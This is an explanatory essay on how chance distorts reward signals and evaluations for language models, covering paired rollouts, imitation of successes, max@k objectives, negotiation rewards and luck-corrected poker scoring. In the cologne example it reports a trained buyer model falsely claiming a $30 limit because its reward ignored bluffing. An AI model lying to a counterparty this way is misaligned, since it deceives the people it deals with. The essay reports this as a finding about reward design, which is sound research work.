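Giving all rollouts in a group the same luck can make comparisons fairer, if the advantages keep the sizes of gains and losses. Sakib tested this with the small model that handled customer requests in a simulated office. In the "independent" version, each of a task's eight rollouts had its own schedule of tool failures, while in the "paired" version all eight shared one. The simulator tied each failure to a particular event, such as the second attempt to read a certain order, so the shared schedule still applied when rollouts acted in a different sequence. Each rollout's chance of a failure was the same in both versions.

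Pairing removes the environment's contribution to the difference between two rewards. If σ²ₑ is the variance from the environment and σ²ₘ is the rest, the difference has variance 2(σ²ₑ + σ²ₘ) for independent rollouts and 2σ²ₘ for paired ones. Sakib also proves that pairing leaves the average update correct for the leave-one-out method. The proof doesn't cover the version with division, which Sakib used in training.

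In a second set of runs, the luck came instead from a grader that randomly marked 10% of correct attempts as wrong. Suppose eight attempts are all correct and the grader fails one. The average reward is 0.875, and the sample standard deviation is about 0.354. The wrongly graded attempt gets an advantage of −0.875/0.354 = −2.47, while the other seven get +0.35 each. The algorithm strongly discourages a correct attempt because of one grading error. Without the division by the standard deviation, the advantages would be −0.875 and +0.125.

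Of the groups in which all eight attempts were correct, 55.8% had some false difference in their grades when each attempt had its own grading luck. With pairing, none did, because the grader failed either all eight attempts or none of them, so every advantage was zero.

The evidence that pairing improves learning is weaker. Sakib ran three training runs of each version, with different random seeds. After training with tool failures, the paired models completed an average of 66.8% of the test tasks, against 61.8% for the other version. The differences for each seed were 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 percentage points. But the main criterion, which Sakib had registered in advance, required the paired version's average success over the learning curve to be at least 0.03 higher, with a positive difference for every seed. The average difference was +0.037, but one seed had a difference of −0.002, so the study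 missed the criterion.

It also missed the same criterion for grading errors, where the difference was +0.003 (95% interval −0.029 to +0.033). Another test measured how well the models recovered when the first attempt at every change to the records failed. The paired models did 5.4 points better and met the registered rule, but the interval ran from −1.0 to +12.2 points. Sakib disclosed that one of the paired runs was a pilot completed before the plan was registered. Repeating another run on different hardware changed its learning-curve score by 0.05, more than the average difference between the two versions.

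Pairing also has a drawback. The model learns nothing from a group whose eight rewards are identical, and with tool failures this happened in 52% to 54% of the paired groups, compared with about 13% of the independent ones. Still, pairing reduced the variance of the undivided updates at all eight points in training where Sakib measured it, by 40% to 63% for tool failures and 21% to 30% for grading errors.

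Sakib's counterexample shows that this reduction isn't guaranteed. In it, a model answers in groups of eight, choosing a right or a wrong answer with equal probability, and the grader fails 10% of right answers. Pairing reduces the variance of the difference between two rewards from 0.495 to 0.450, but it makes the variance of the update 2.2 times as large. A typical group gives a strong, consistent signal for the right answer. Independent errors weaken that signal slightly in about a third of groups, whereas a shared error removes it entirely in one group out of ten.

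Sakib's tasks were graded as success or failure, so the problem in the three-state example could not arise. An engineer who rewards a model by profit and pairs its rollouts should remove the division, because otherwise pairing can make a dominated option look better.

### Imitating successful attempts

Some engineers keep only the successful attempts and train the model to imitate them. Bayes' rule gives the share of each choice among the examples that remain:

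P(choice | success) = P(success | choice) · P(choice) / P(success)

The effect of training depends heavily on what counts as success. Suppose a model chooses equally often between a sure payoff of 1 and a 10% chance of 5. If any payoff of at least 1 is a success, gambles make up one in eleven of the training examples, and the model learns to gamble less often. If only payoffs above 1 count, every example is a winning gamble, and the data no longer includes the losing gambles that would have shown the risk.

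Each round of imitation multiplies the odds of the model choosing one strategy over another by the ratio of their success rates. The strategy that gains 1 in 99% of cases and loses 200 in the rest loses about 1 on average, while a sounder plan that gains 1 in 95% of cases and loses 1 in the rest gains 0.9 on average. If the model starts out choosing each equally often, 50 rounds raise the odds of the first to (99/95)⁵⁰, or about 8 to 1, because the training ignores the size of the losses.

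Imitation works better when only success or failure matters, as with a mathematical answer. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that in that case imitation and an idealized form of GRPO both maximize a rescaled version of the probability of success, so a higher probability is always better.

Other methods keep the failures but label every attempt with its result. The Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, learns to predict which action accompanied a given total reward. To use it, an engineer specifies a high reward and follows the predicted action. Similarly, a language model could be trained on proposals labelled with their results and then asked for "a proposal that achieved an excellent result".

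Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed how this fails when results depend on chance. In their gambling example, the data came from someone choosing at random among three actions. One always paid 1. Another paid 1 half the time but lost so much otherwise that it averaged −2.5. The third was also a gamble, but never paid exactly 1. Among the attempts that earned 1, Bayes' rule gives the bad gamble a share of

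(1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1) = 1/3

A model asked for a reward of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average reward is 1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 ≈ −0.17. More data only makes it reproduce these proportions more accurately.

Paster and colleagues' solution, ESPER, labels each attempt with the average reward of a group of attempts instead of its own reward. One neural network groups the attempts by how the agent behaved, and a second checks that the groups contain no information about the environment's chance events. ESPER then trains the agent to act according to each group's average. In the gambling example, the agent learned to take the sure reward every time. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, it won 81% of games, compared with 57% for the Decision Transformer. The method depends on predicting the environment fairly well,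 which would be hard for a treaty negotiation.

In *Dichotomy of Control*, also from 2022, Yang and colleagues proposed another way to separate what an agent controls from what it doesn't, and found a counterexample to the original theory behind ESPER. In the corrected version, the labels must reveal nothing about chance events, even to someone who knows the whole history of the attempt.

### Training for the best of several attempts

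Some recent methods deliberately encourage risk by training the model to maximize the expected value of the best result among k attempts. This objective is called max@k, or pass@k when each attempt either succeeds or fails. In the choice between the sure 1 and the 10% chance of 5, the ideal model for k = 4 gambles about 78% of the time. The best of its four attempts averages 1.87 and a single attempt averages 0.61, whereas a model that always plays safe gets 1 in both cases.

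This is sensible if the user can see all four results and keep the best, as a programmer can by running four versions of a program and discarding three. A government can't negotiate a treaty four times and sign the most successful version, so it would get the average of 0.61.

Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar example, in which a safe option almost always pays 1/2 and a risky one pays 1 a quarter of the time. With two attempts, the best fixed plan is to try each option once, which averages almost 5/8. A slightly better plan is to try the safe option first and the risky one only if the safe one pays. They also prove that learning the best strategy for k attempts can take about k times as much data as ordinary training, because small chances of a large reward matter more and the model has to estimate them more precisely.

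The main argument for these objectives is that they help a model explore. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, found that training for the best of several attempts could restart learning on hard problems where ordinary training had stalled. They suggest that it encourages the model to try a wider range of solutions. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, argue that a language model starts training with strong habits, and that rewarding its average result can trap it in a fairly good solution. Their objective is

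(1/β) · log E[e^(βR)]

which is close to the average reward when β is near zero and approaches the largest possible reward as β grows. They tested it on a choice among 100 actions with fixed rewards, starting from a model that strongly preferred an action worth 0.6. Ordinary training stayed there, while training with β of at least 4 found the best action, worth 1.

Jiang's test involved no luck, so a high reward always indicated a good action. When luck is involved, the same formula treats a lucky result like a discovery. Suppose the earlier gamble is put on a scale from 0 to 1, so that the safe option gives a reward of 0.2 and the gamble gives a reward of 1 with probability 10%. The objective ranks the gamble above the safe option once β exceeds about 1.5. At β = 4, it values the gamble at 0.46, although the gamble's average reward is 0.1. A setting strong enough to escape a bad habit in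 Jiang's test would therefore train a model to take this gamble.

Seeking the maximum can be right for scientific discovery. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one problem at a time, with an objective based on the same exponential formula. They wanted a single record-breaking solution, however poor the average attempt was. Their method produced a program for a graphics processor that ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. Anyone can check the speed by running the program again, which would soon expose a lucky measurement.

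Even for exploration, more emphasis on the best results isn't always better. *CURIO* (2026) warns that a large β can make a model neglect promising approaches that don't yet score well, and Jiang and colleagues found that a large β eventually slows learning. *RiskPO* (2025) uses the opposite, a risk-averse objective, and also reports better reasoning and more efficient training. An engineer who wants a model to explore can therefore consider other methods before choosing one that rewards gambling, especially if the model will give advice that a client can follow only once.

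## Rewarding a negotiator for the deal reached

Outcome-based reward is easy to apply to negotiation because a program can score the price of a completed deal, but that price depends on the other side as well as on the negotiator. A buyer who pays $950 for a used laptop may have bargained badly with a seller who would have taken $700, or very well with one who would have refused $949.

### When no deal is the right result

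In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues give each side a reservation price, the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. Neither side knows the other's. In their laptop example, the buyer will pay up to $1,200 and the seller will accept $900 or more. Any price from $900 to $1,200 leaves both sides at least as well off as no deal, and a price of $1,050 splits the $300 gain from the deal equally.

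In a second example, the buyer will pay at most $850 and the seller wants at least $1,100. The seller asks for $1,300, the buyer offers $800, each tells the other roughly where its limit is, and the buyer leaves. Walking away is right because any price would leave at least one side worse off, but a grader who counts completed deals would mark it as a failure. When Bergemann's team drew reservation prices at random, about 35% of cases had no acceptable price. A pair of negotiators who closed more than about 65% of all cases must therefore have made some deals at a loss to one side.

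The deal a negotiator reaches depends partly on luck, because the negotiator doesn't control the other side's reservation price, its temperament, or whether an acceptable range exists. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to buy products from Amazon listings and tested it against sellers with different instructions. On a scale where 1 means capturing the whole range, the model averaged 0.77 against an ordinary seller, 0.70 against one that begged, 0.50 against one that insulted it, and 0.12 against one that refused almost every offer. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.40 as a buyer against the ordinary seller. A grader who compared only GPT-5.4's score against the ordinary seller with the trained model's score against the seller that refused almost every offer would pick GPT-5.4, the weaker negotiator.

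### Scoring the share of the range

The reward that Liu and colleagues used for a completed deal was

R = (budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

where the budget and the cost are the two reservation prices. Suppose the buyer's budget is 100. Paying 80 when the seller's cost is 60 scores 20/40 = 0.5, and paying 95 when the cost is 90 scores 5/10 = 0.5. The first buyer saved four times as much money, but both captured half of what was available. The luck of meeting a seller with low costs drops out of the score.

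The trainer can calculate this only because the simulator reveals the seller's cost. In a real purchase, the cost usually stays secret after the deal, so a price of 95 could be a very good result or a very bad one.

In this study, each group of eight rollouts had the same product, budget and cost, so comparing a rollout with its group's average already removes much of the luck of getting a generous range. Dividing by the range also stops expensive products from dominating the training.

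But the division can change which offer is best, because the buyer doesn't know the range when it bargains. Suppose the budget is 100, the seller's cost is equally likely to be 60 or 90, and the seller accepts any offer that covers its cost. The buyer can make one offer:

| Offer | Saving if cost is 60 | Saving if cost is 90 | Average saving | Average share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | No deal | 20 | 0.5 |
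| 90 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.625 |

Offering 60 saves twice as much money on average, but offering 90 earns the higher reward, because a saving of 10 counts as the entire range when the cost is 90. A model rewarded for its share of the range would therefore be too willing to offer a high price in this case. If the client wants to save money, the trainer should divide the saving by something the buyer can already see, such as its own budget. This doesn't change which offer is best, but the score still depends on luck because the seller's cost varies. The share of the range is safer for comparing negotiators afterwards than as a reward.

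### Learning to haggle, and the deadlock on the way

Liu and colleagues trained the model for 60 iterations of 512 negotiations each. Before training, it usually opened close to its budget. During the first 12 iterations, it learned to make much lower opening offers, because lower prices earned higher rewards.

Between iterations 12 and 20, the offers were so low that sellers kept walking away. Conversations grew longer, the share of completed deals fell to its lowest point, and the average reward stopped rising. A few very cheap purchases offset the many zero rewards from failed talks. The model then raised its opening offers a little, and the share of completed deals rose again. After iteration 30, it lowered its offers again, but about 90% of the negotiations where a deal was possible still ended in one. Liu's team attributes the difference to better persuasion.

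Negotiations over one test item, a bottle of cologne, show how training changed the model's bargaining. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. The untrained model opened at $50, then revealed its budget and paid all of it. The trained model opened at $10, falsely told the seller that it could pay no more than $30, and got the cologne for that price, earning a reward of 0.79. The reward depended only on the price and on keeping to the rules, so the model was not penalized for bluffing.

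The talks deadlocked because sellers refused offers that were too low, not because of bad luck. Stopping at iteration 20 and concluding that the reward didn't work would have been a mistake. The zeros for failed talks were enough for the model to learn to concede, so adding a bonus for closing deals wouldn't have helped.

### A reward that can't tell a walk-away from a bad deal

Bergemann and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters (8B and 14B). They first trained the models to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had held with itself, then used GRPO, the group-based method described earlier, to train them against GPT-4.1.

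The GRPO reward had a maximum of 2.5 points. Up to 1.5 came from using the negotiation software correctly and making consistent offers. The remaining point was for the result. If the model made an acceptable deal, this part of the reward equalled its share of the bargaining range. The model got zero for the result if it made a deal at a loss, and also if it sensibly walked away.

Imitation raised the 8B buyer's average share of the gains in completed deals with GPT-4.1 from 22.4% to 40.8%, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 20.4%. As a seller facing o3-mini, an opponent it hadn't trained against, the 8B model made irrational deals in 4.00% of the cases with no acceptable price. Imitation cut this rate to 0.25%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 6.50%.

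With 400 cases at each stage, those percentages represent 16, 1 and 26 bad deals. The difference between 16 and 26 could be chance, so it isn't clear that the model ended up worse than it began. The rise from 1 to 26 is far too large to be explained by which cases happened to be in the test.

Luck in the training rewards doesn't explain it well either, because no number of rollouts would distinguish a loss-making deal from walking away if both score zero. Closing a deal could never score worse for its result than walking away, and often scored better, so nothing corrected a model that had developed a general habit of closing when closing was wrong. This is a plain mistake in the reward, and Bergemann's team recommend an explicit penalty for deals beyond the reservation price.

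The 14B seller had the same reward but made irrational deals in at most 0.25% of cases at every stage. Bergemann's team say they can't separate the effect of size from that of differences in the models' earlier training. Reinforcement learning also updated all of the 8B model's parameters but less than 1% of the 14B model's. A flawed reward doesn't always produce bad behavior and may only fail to prevent it.

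The fall in the 8B buyer's share is harder to explain. Bergemann's team blame the same feature of the reward, that a deal could earn something and a walk-away couldn't. But when an acceptable range exists, the client also gains only from a deal, and the reward was still higher for a better price. The consistency score may have contributed. A model that turned down an offer and later accepted a worse one lost 0.25 points, slightly more than it gained by raising its share from 20% to 40%. Accepting early was a safe way to avoid that penalty.

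The share of the gains in completed deals can also mislead, because it leaves out the deals that failed. When a deal was possible, imitation cut the 14B seller's rate of completed deals with GPT-4.1 from 97.3% to 49.3%. Before imitation, the seller captured about 38% of all the available gains (0.973 × 0.394). Imitation raised shares by at most 40 percentage points in any test, so the seller captured at most about 39% afterwards (0.493 × 0.794). It therefore got much better prices but little or no more of the total gains. The 8B buyer did improve overall, because it also closed more deals after imitation, and its share of all the available gains rose from about 12% to 28%.

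### One seller and several buyers

Several of the researchers behind the Amazon study then trained a seller that bargained with three buyers in separate conversations. The seller could send only seven messages in total, so it had to find out which buyer would pay most without spending too many messages on the others. In this second study, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, used the reward

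R = (price − cost) / (list price − cost)

with a maximum of 1. No deal scored 0, and offering to sell below cost scored −1. The seller knew both its cost and the list price, so this division doesn't distort its choices in the way that dividing by a hidden range can.

The training limited the role of luck in the buyers' budgets but did not remove it. One buyer always had a budget between 100% and 115% of the list price, so a perfect score was possible in principle. The negotiator could not learn anything about the buyers' budgets from their opening offers.

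The model learned in a different order from the buyer in the first study. In the first 12 steps, it stopped offering to sell below cost, which it had done in about a quarter of negotiations. It then closed more deals, but at prices barely above cost. It did not learn to approach more buyers, identify the richest, and hold out for a high price until after step 30. In the final tests, it earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.12 for GPT-5.1, and 99.5% of its deals were with the buyer who could pay most.

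A second test had five buyers with budgets drawn at random from 40% to 115% of the list price. The chance that none of them could afford the list price was about 33% (0.8⁵), and in those cases even a perfect seller would score below 1. The trained model averaged a score of 0.540 and closed 70.7% of its negotiations, while GPT-5.1 averaged 0.400 and closed 95.1%. The trained model earned more by accepting many more failed negotiations, which makes sense only if the seller loses little when a negotiation fails.

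### Scoring walk-aways, deadlocks and bad deals

A fourth study, *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026), scored failed talks differently. It trained sellers to agree on contracts with seven to ten terms, and scored each contract from 0 for the seller's worst possible terms to 1 for its best. Failing to reach a deal scored −0.3, so even the worst contract scored higher than leaving without a deal.

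The four rewards treat the main results as follows, ignoring small penalties and points for following the rules:

| Result | Liu and colleagues, one seller | Bergemann and colleagues | Liu and colleagues, several buyers | Tabacof and Joglekar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable deal | Share of the range | Share of the range | Share of the gap between list price and cost | Place between own worst and best contract |
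| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Deal beyond the reservation price | −1 | 0 | −1 | Doesn't arise |

If the client can walk away without losing anything, failing to reach a deal should score zero, whether or not any terms were acceptable to both sides. A penalty of −0.3 would make the model accept deals that leave the client slightly worse off, to avoid the larger penalty. The penalty suits a client who has no alternative and would be worse off without a contract.

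A deal at a loss should score lower than walking away without a deal. Both studies by Liu's team gave every such deal a score of −1, and their models almost completely stopped breaking their price limits. A flat penalty is the same for a loss of $1 as for a loss of $1,000, which is reasonable when the limit is absolute. If the limit is only a guideline, the penalty should grow with the loss.

The penalty for a deadlock should reflect the actual harm it causes, including delay. Raising it further just to get more deals would produce a weaker negotiator.

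It helps to grade negotiations where some range of terms is acceptable to both sides separately from those where no such range exists. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with simulated opponents whose reservation price, urgency and stance the grader knows. A negotiator should often reach a deal when there is an acceptable range and walk away when there isn't. A single deal rate for both kinds of case would reward a model for making deals when it should have walked away.

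Zhang's team also separate bad judgment from unavoidable uncertainty. They run the same negotiation with the model's ordinary information, then with the exact probabilities a perfect reasoner would assign to the opponent's hidden traits, and then with the traits themselves. Any improvement from the probabilities points to poor inference by the model. Any further improvement from the traits shows how much the model was held back by information it couldn't have had. The remaining gap between its result and that of the best possible strategy comes from failing to use the information it was given.

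Outside a simulator, a grader usually can't tell whether an acceptable range existed. But knowing the client's reservation price is enough to check whether the negotiator agreed to anything worse than that price, or walked away from an open offer that was better. Walking away isn't always a mistake, since holding out might have been a good gamble.

The choice of opponents also affects the score. Tabacof and Joglekar trained their sellers against two GPT models and tested them against a newer GPT model and Claude Sonnet 5. One small seller, trained at a high learning rate, scored 0.175 more against the GPT buyer than against Claude, while the gap for other sellers of that size was at most 0.079. That seller may have learned the habits of GPT buyers, but the study used only one test buyer from each family, so it can't show whether the model family caused the gap.

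A reward based only on the client's share also leaves out the other side's losses. For the two largest sellers at the standard learning rate, the buyer's losses equalled 88% and 93% of the seller's gains. A company that expects to deal with the same buyer for years might not want gains that come mostly at the buyer's expense.

### When a breakdown is very costly

Brinkmanship means deliberately risking a breakdown to get better terms, so it is a gamble. Suppose a negotiator can accept an offer worth s or hold out for one worth h, with probability p of getting it. If a breakdown costs c, holding out is better on average when

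p·h − (1 − p)·c > s

Suppose settling is worth s = 0.5 and holding out successfully is worth h = 0.9. If a breakdown is worth 0, holding out is the better choice only when its success rate is above 56%. The rate must be above 67% if a breakdown is worth −0.3, and above 96% if it is worth −10.

In the study by Liu and colleagues, whether the trained buyer is a better negotiator than GPT-5.4 depends on c. Against a GPT-5.4 seller, the trained buyer completed 75.0% of deals and earned an average reward of 0.408, while GPT-5.4 as the buyer completed 91.4% and earned 0.182. The trained model is clearly better at buying cologne, because a shopper who fails to agree with one seller can go to another. But its breakdown rate was 16.4 percentage points higher, and its average reward was only 0.226 higher. If each breakdown cost more than about 1.4 times the bargaining range (0.226/0.164), GPT-5.4 would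 be the better negotiator. In the five-buyer test, the break-even cost of a breakdown was only about 0.6 times the gap between list price and cost.

Suppose a manufacturer is negotiating with the only supplier of an essential part. The range of acceptable prices is $2 million wide, and a breakdown would stop the factory and cost $20 million. At the same rates of success, the hard bargainer would on average gain $0.8 million from better prices and lose $5 million from breakdowns. The softer one would gain $0.4 million and lose $1.7 million. The manufacturer should therefore choose the softer negotiator. But the harder one gets a deal three times in four, usually at a much better price, so a board that judged by the result would usually praise the wrong choice.

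In principle, the reservation price should already include the cost of failing to reach a deal. A manufacturer facing a $20 million stoppage if talks fail should be willing to pay far more than its ordinary purchasing budget. If an engineer trains a model with that budget as the limit and scores no deal as zero, the model will reject prices the company should accept.

A buyer making many small purchases can also measure how often hard bargaining fails and adjust. This isn't possible in a single negotiation, and a simulator gives only a rough idea of the risk. The same trained buyer failed to reach 8% of possible deals with the ordinary seller, 25% with GPT-5.4, and 60% with the stubborn seller. Before using it in a one-time negotiation, the client would need to know which of these sellers the real one resembles.

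## Subtracting luck from a result

A negotiator's score depends partly on which seller turns up, and averaging out that luck can take hundreds of negotiations. If the grader can see the chance events, it is quicker to estimate how much they helped or hurt and subtract that from the result. If this removed nine-tenths of the variance caused by luck, four results would be as informative as the 36 in the earlier field of advisers.

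### Comparing people who faced the same conditions

The simplest way to correct for luck requires no probabilities. In duplicate bridge, several tables play the same deal, and the organisers compare each pair's score with the scores of other pairs who held the same cards. A pair that loses 100 points has done well if every other pair with those cards lost 400. This comparison removes the luck of the deal without anyone having to estimate what the cards were worth.

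In two-player poker, organisers can replay each deal with the seats swapped. In 2007, the professionals Phil Laak and Ali Eslami played separate matches against a program called Polaris. In Eslami's match, Polaris held the cards that Laak held in his, and vice versa. According to the University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship*, Laak won $2,670 and Eslami lost $2,275. Laak's match alone would have looked like a comfortable human victory. Together, the humans finished $395 ahead after 3,990 duplicated hands, which was not a statistically significant difference.

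Duplicate play leaves some luck in the result, because two players with the same cards may bet differently and then face different situations. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, language models that received the same pair of aces finished the hand with results ranging from a loss of 72 chips to a gain of 467. That spread reflects both how well they played and how their opponents happened to respond.

The comparison also has to keep the size of the differences. Many bridge clubs award points for each pair beaten, whatever the margin, which creates the same bad incentive as rewarding an adviser for beating the alternative. Counting wins can give a very different result from adding up the margins. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a poker contest between ten language models, using duplicate deals. Grok 4 came third by average winnings but had a winning record against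 only three of its nine opponents. Most of its profit came from large wins over a few weak models.

Outside games, a company can compare regional managers who went through the same recession, and an engineer can give paired rollouts the same chance events. But a government that negotiates a treaty can't compare its result with that of another government in the same position.

### Subtracting a term that averages zero

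A grader with nobody to compare can still use a control variate, which is something observable that rises and falls with luck and has a known average. If x is the result, w is the control variate and ω is its average, the corrected score is

x − c·(w − ω)

where c sets the strength of the correction. Because w − ω averages zero, subtracting any fixed multiple of it leaves the average score unchanged. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, give the standard result that the best choice of c is Cov(x, w)/Var(w), which leaves a fraction 1 − r² of the variance, where r is the correlation between x and w. A correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variance. To need only a tenth as many results, the grader has to find a control variate with a correlation of about 0.95.

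In a card game, the natural control variate is the estimated value of the player's position after each chance event. Suppose half of all deals are strong and worth 6 chips on average, and the other half are weak and worth −6. A player receives a strong deal and bets well enough to reach a position worth 8. The last card will make the position worth 20 with probability 1/4 and 4 otherwise, so the average is still 8. The card makes it worth 4, and after a final round of betting the player wins 5.

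| Stage | Value before | Value after | Luck | Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal | 0 | 6 | +6 | |
| First betting | 6 | 8 | | +2 |
| Last card | 8 | 4 | −4 | |
| Final betting | 4 | 5 | | +1 |
| Total | | | +2 | +3 |

With c = 1, the corrected score is 5 − 2 = 3. Another player who received a weak deal, had no further luck either way and lost 1 chip would score −1 + 6 = 5, more than the winner's 3. The "play" column includes the opponent's mistakes as well as the player's own skill, because the grader cannot separate them here.

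The correction requires accurate odds but not accurate value estimates. If the grader wrongly thinks that a strong deal is worth 10 and a weak one −10, the correction becomes 10 chips instead of 6, but it still averages zero. The error makes the scores noisier than they could be, but no player gains from it in the long run.

### AIVAT

Correcting for the cards leaves out luck that the players create themselves. A good poker player has to be unpredictable, and might bluff with a certain hand one time in three. Luck partly determines whether the player bluffs when a bluff would work. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) corrects for this too, but the grader must know how likely the player was to choose each action, which is possible when the player is a program.

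AIVAT first uses the fact that the opponent can't see the player's private cards and would have acted the same way whatever they were. It replaces the actual result with an average over all the private hands the player might have held, giving more weight to those with which the player was more likely to have made the same bets. Then, for every random choice by the dealer or the player, it adds

(average value of all the options, weighted by their probabilities) − (value of the option that occurred)

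On average, the value of the option that occurs equals the weighted average of the values of all the options. Each of these terms therefore averages zero, however poor the value estimates are. This makes the corrected score unbiased, so a player can't raise its average score by adapting its style to the method. The score still includes the effect of the opponent's choices, because the grader doesn't know their probabilities.

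Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The standard deviation fell from 26.0 chips per hand to 8.1, so reaching the same precision takes about a tenth as many hands. Correcting for the cards alone reduced it only to 21.3, which cuts the number of hands needed by about a third. Most of the benefit came from knowing the player's strategy. Better value estimates would also help. *AIVAT* used rough ones, and *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that the method reduced variance even further in tests of DeepStack, a stronger poker program.

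Correcting for luck can turn a loss into a win. Poker players measure results in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Over 10,000 hands against professionals, the program Pluribus lost 7.0 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 8.8. After correction with AIVAT, the result was a win of 4.8 with a standard error of 2.5. Kim and Sandholm didn't have Pluribus's action probabilities, so they could correct only for the cards. One established method for this gave a loss of 9.8 with a standard error of 8.5, hardly more precise than the raw result.

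Kim and Sandholm also showed how a grader could abuse the method. By adjusting the value estimates after seeing the hands, they "proved" with overwhelming statistical significance that each of the 14 players had won, and also that each had lost. When they adjusted the estimates to minimize the variance, every player appeared to win about 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because players can win only from each other. AIVAT is guaranteed to be unbiased only if the grader fixes the value estimates without looking at the results being corrected.

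*AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) relaxes this rule by proving that the estimates can improve during a contest if the correction for each hand uses only earlier hands. Across 71,439 hands played by 15 language-model agents, AIVAT cut the variance by a median factor of 54. With an approximate statistical guarantee, and stopping as soon as the target precision was reached, estimating an agent's average result to within one big blind per hand took 74 times as many raw hands as corrected ones. With an exact guarantee, it took only 1.37 times as many, because the exact method also depends on the largest possible payoff, which AIVAT doesn't reduce.

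The method also addresses the problem of stopping a contest as soon as the result looks favorable. In a simulation with no real difference, a grader who kept checking an ordinary confidence interval and stopped at the first favorable result reported a difference 61% of the time.

### Poker contests between language models

Some of the contests in 2025 and 2026 made no correction for luck. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that OpenAI's o3 won PokerBattle.ai, a five-day contest between nine models, with a profit of $36,691. Each model played about 3,800 hands. If luck varied as much per hand as in the data for *AIVAT*, the profit of a model with no advantage would have a standard deviation of about $16,000 over that many hands. The winner among nine equally good models would then make at least as much as o3 did about one time in ten. The profit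 is therefore only moderate evidence that o3 was the best player, though this estimate is rough because the *AIVAT* data came from two-player games.

*LLM Poker Arena*, a hobby project, ranked six models by raw win rate after 15,000 hands, played in 1,000-hand matches. GPT-5 won 143 big blinds per 100 hands, while DeepSeek lost the most chips despite winning the most hands. By a rough estimate, the standard error for each model was about 18 big blinds per 100 hands, so luck can't account for GPT-5's lead, though it could account for smaller gaps.

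Other contests reduced luck or corrected for it. Softmax runs a poker ladder for AI players that uses each deck for two hands, with the seats rotated. In *Game Arena*, each pair of models played 10,000 deals twice, making 20,000 hands per pair and 900,000 in total. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested models against a single very strong program and needed only 5,000 hands per model because it scored them with AIVAT, which corrects for luck. GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands cost $1,915, and reaching the same precision without AIVAT would have cost about $19,000.

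Even so, AIVAT couldn't separate the best models. GPT-5.3 lost 16.0 big blinds per 100 hands and GPT-5.4 lost 17.8, with margins of error of 3.0 and 3.7. AIVAT did detect a larger improvement when *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) gave models expert advice for each situation. GPT-5.5's losses against the same program fell from 13.2 to 5.7, a drop of more than twice the combined margin of error. Claude Opus 4.7's losses fell from 17.0 to 8.7, but that improvement is less certain because its result with the advice was much less precise.

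A score still depends on the opponent after luck is removed. Against the other models in *Game Arena*, Grok 4 won 27.1 big blinds per 100 hands and Claude Opus 4.5 won 17.6. Against the strong program, Grok 4 lost 60.0 and Opus 4.5 lost 22.3. The contests also differed in their prompts and stack sizes, but a style that wins a lot of money from weak players may work badly against a strong one.

### Splitting a result into skill and luck

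The table for the card hand is an example of a general rule. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, treat chance as an imaginary player called nature, who moves after each of the agent's choices. Without the discounting they apply to later rewards, their equation is

result = V + ΣA + ΣB

where V is the expected result at the start. Each A is the change in the expected result when the agent makes a choice, and each B is the change when nature moves. They call the A terms skill and the B terms luck.

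In the running example, the adviser chooses between a sure 1 and a 10% chance of 5. Take as the starting point an adviser who picks either option with equal probability, so that V = 0.75:

| Choice and result | V | Skill | Luck | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 0.75 | +0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Gamble that wins | 0.75 | −0.25 | +4.5 | 5 |
| Gamble that loses | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0 |

The gamble gets the same negative score for skill whether it wins or loses. Its luck averages zero, since 0.1 × 4.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0. If an engineer used the skill column as the advantage in the earlier policy-gradient example, every rollout would push the model away from gambling by the same amount, and the engineer wouldn't need 72 rollouts to see the direction.

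The skill score depends on the starting point. If the grader sets V to what a habitual gambler would expect, 0.5, the gamble scores zero and the safe option scores +0.5. All advisers need the same starting point, because a grader who compared each adviser with that adviser's own habits would find nothing wrong with a consistent gambler. The expected value of the best available choice is a sensible starting point, because the score then measures how much the decision lowered the client's expected result.

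The skill scores in this example depend only on the odds, so a grader who knew the odds could have calculated the scores before the gamble was settled, and the result adds nothing. Results become useful when the grader knows only some of the odds. In poker, everyone knows the probability of each card but not how the opponent will play, so the corrected result still contains information the grader couldn't have calculated.

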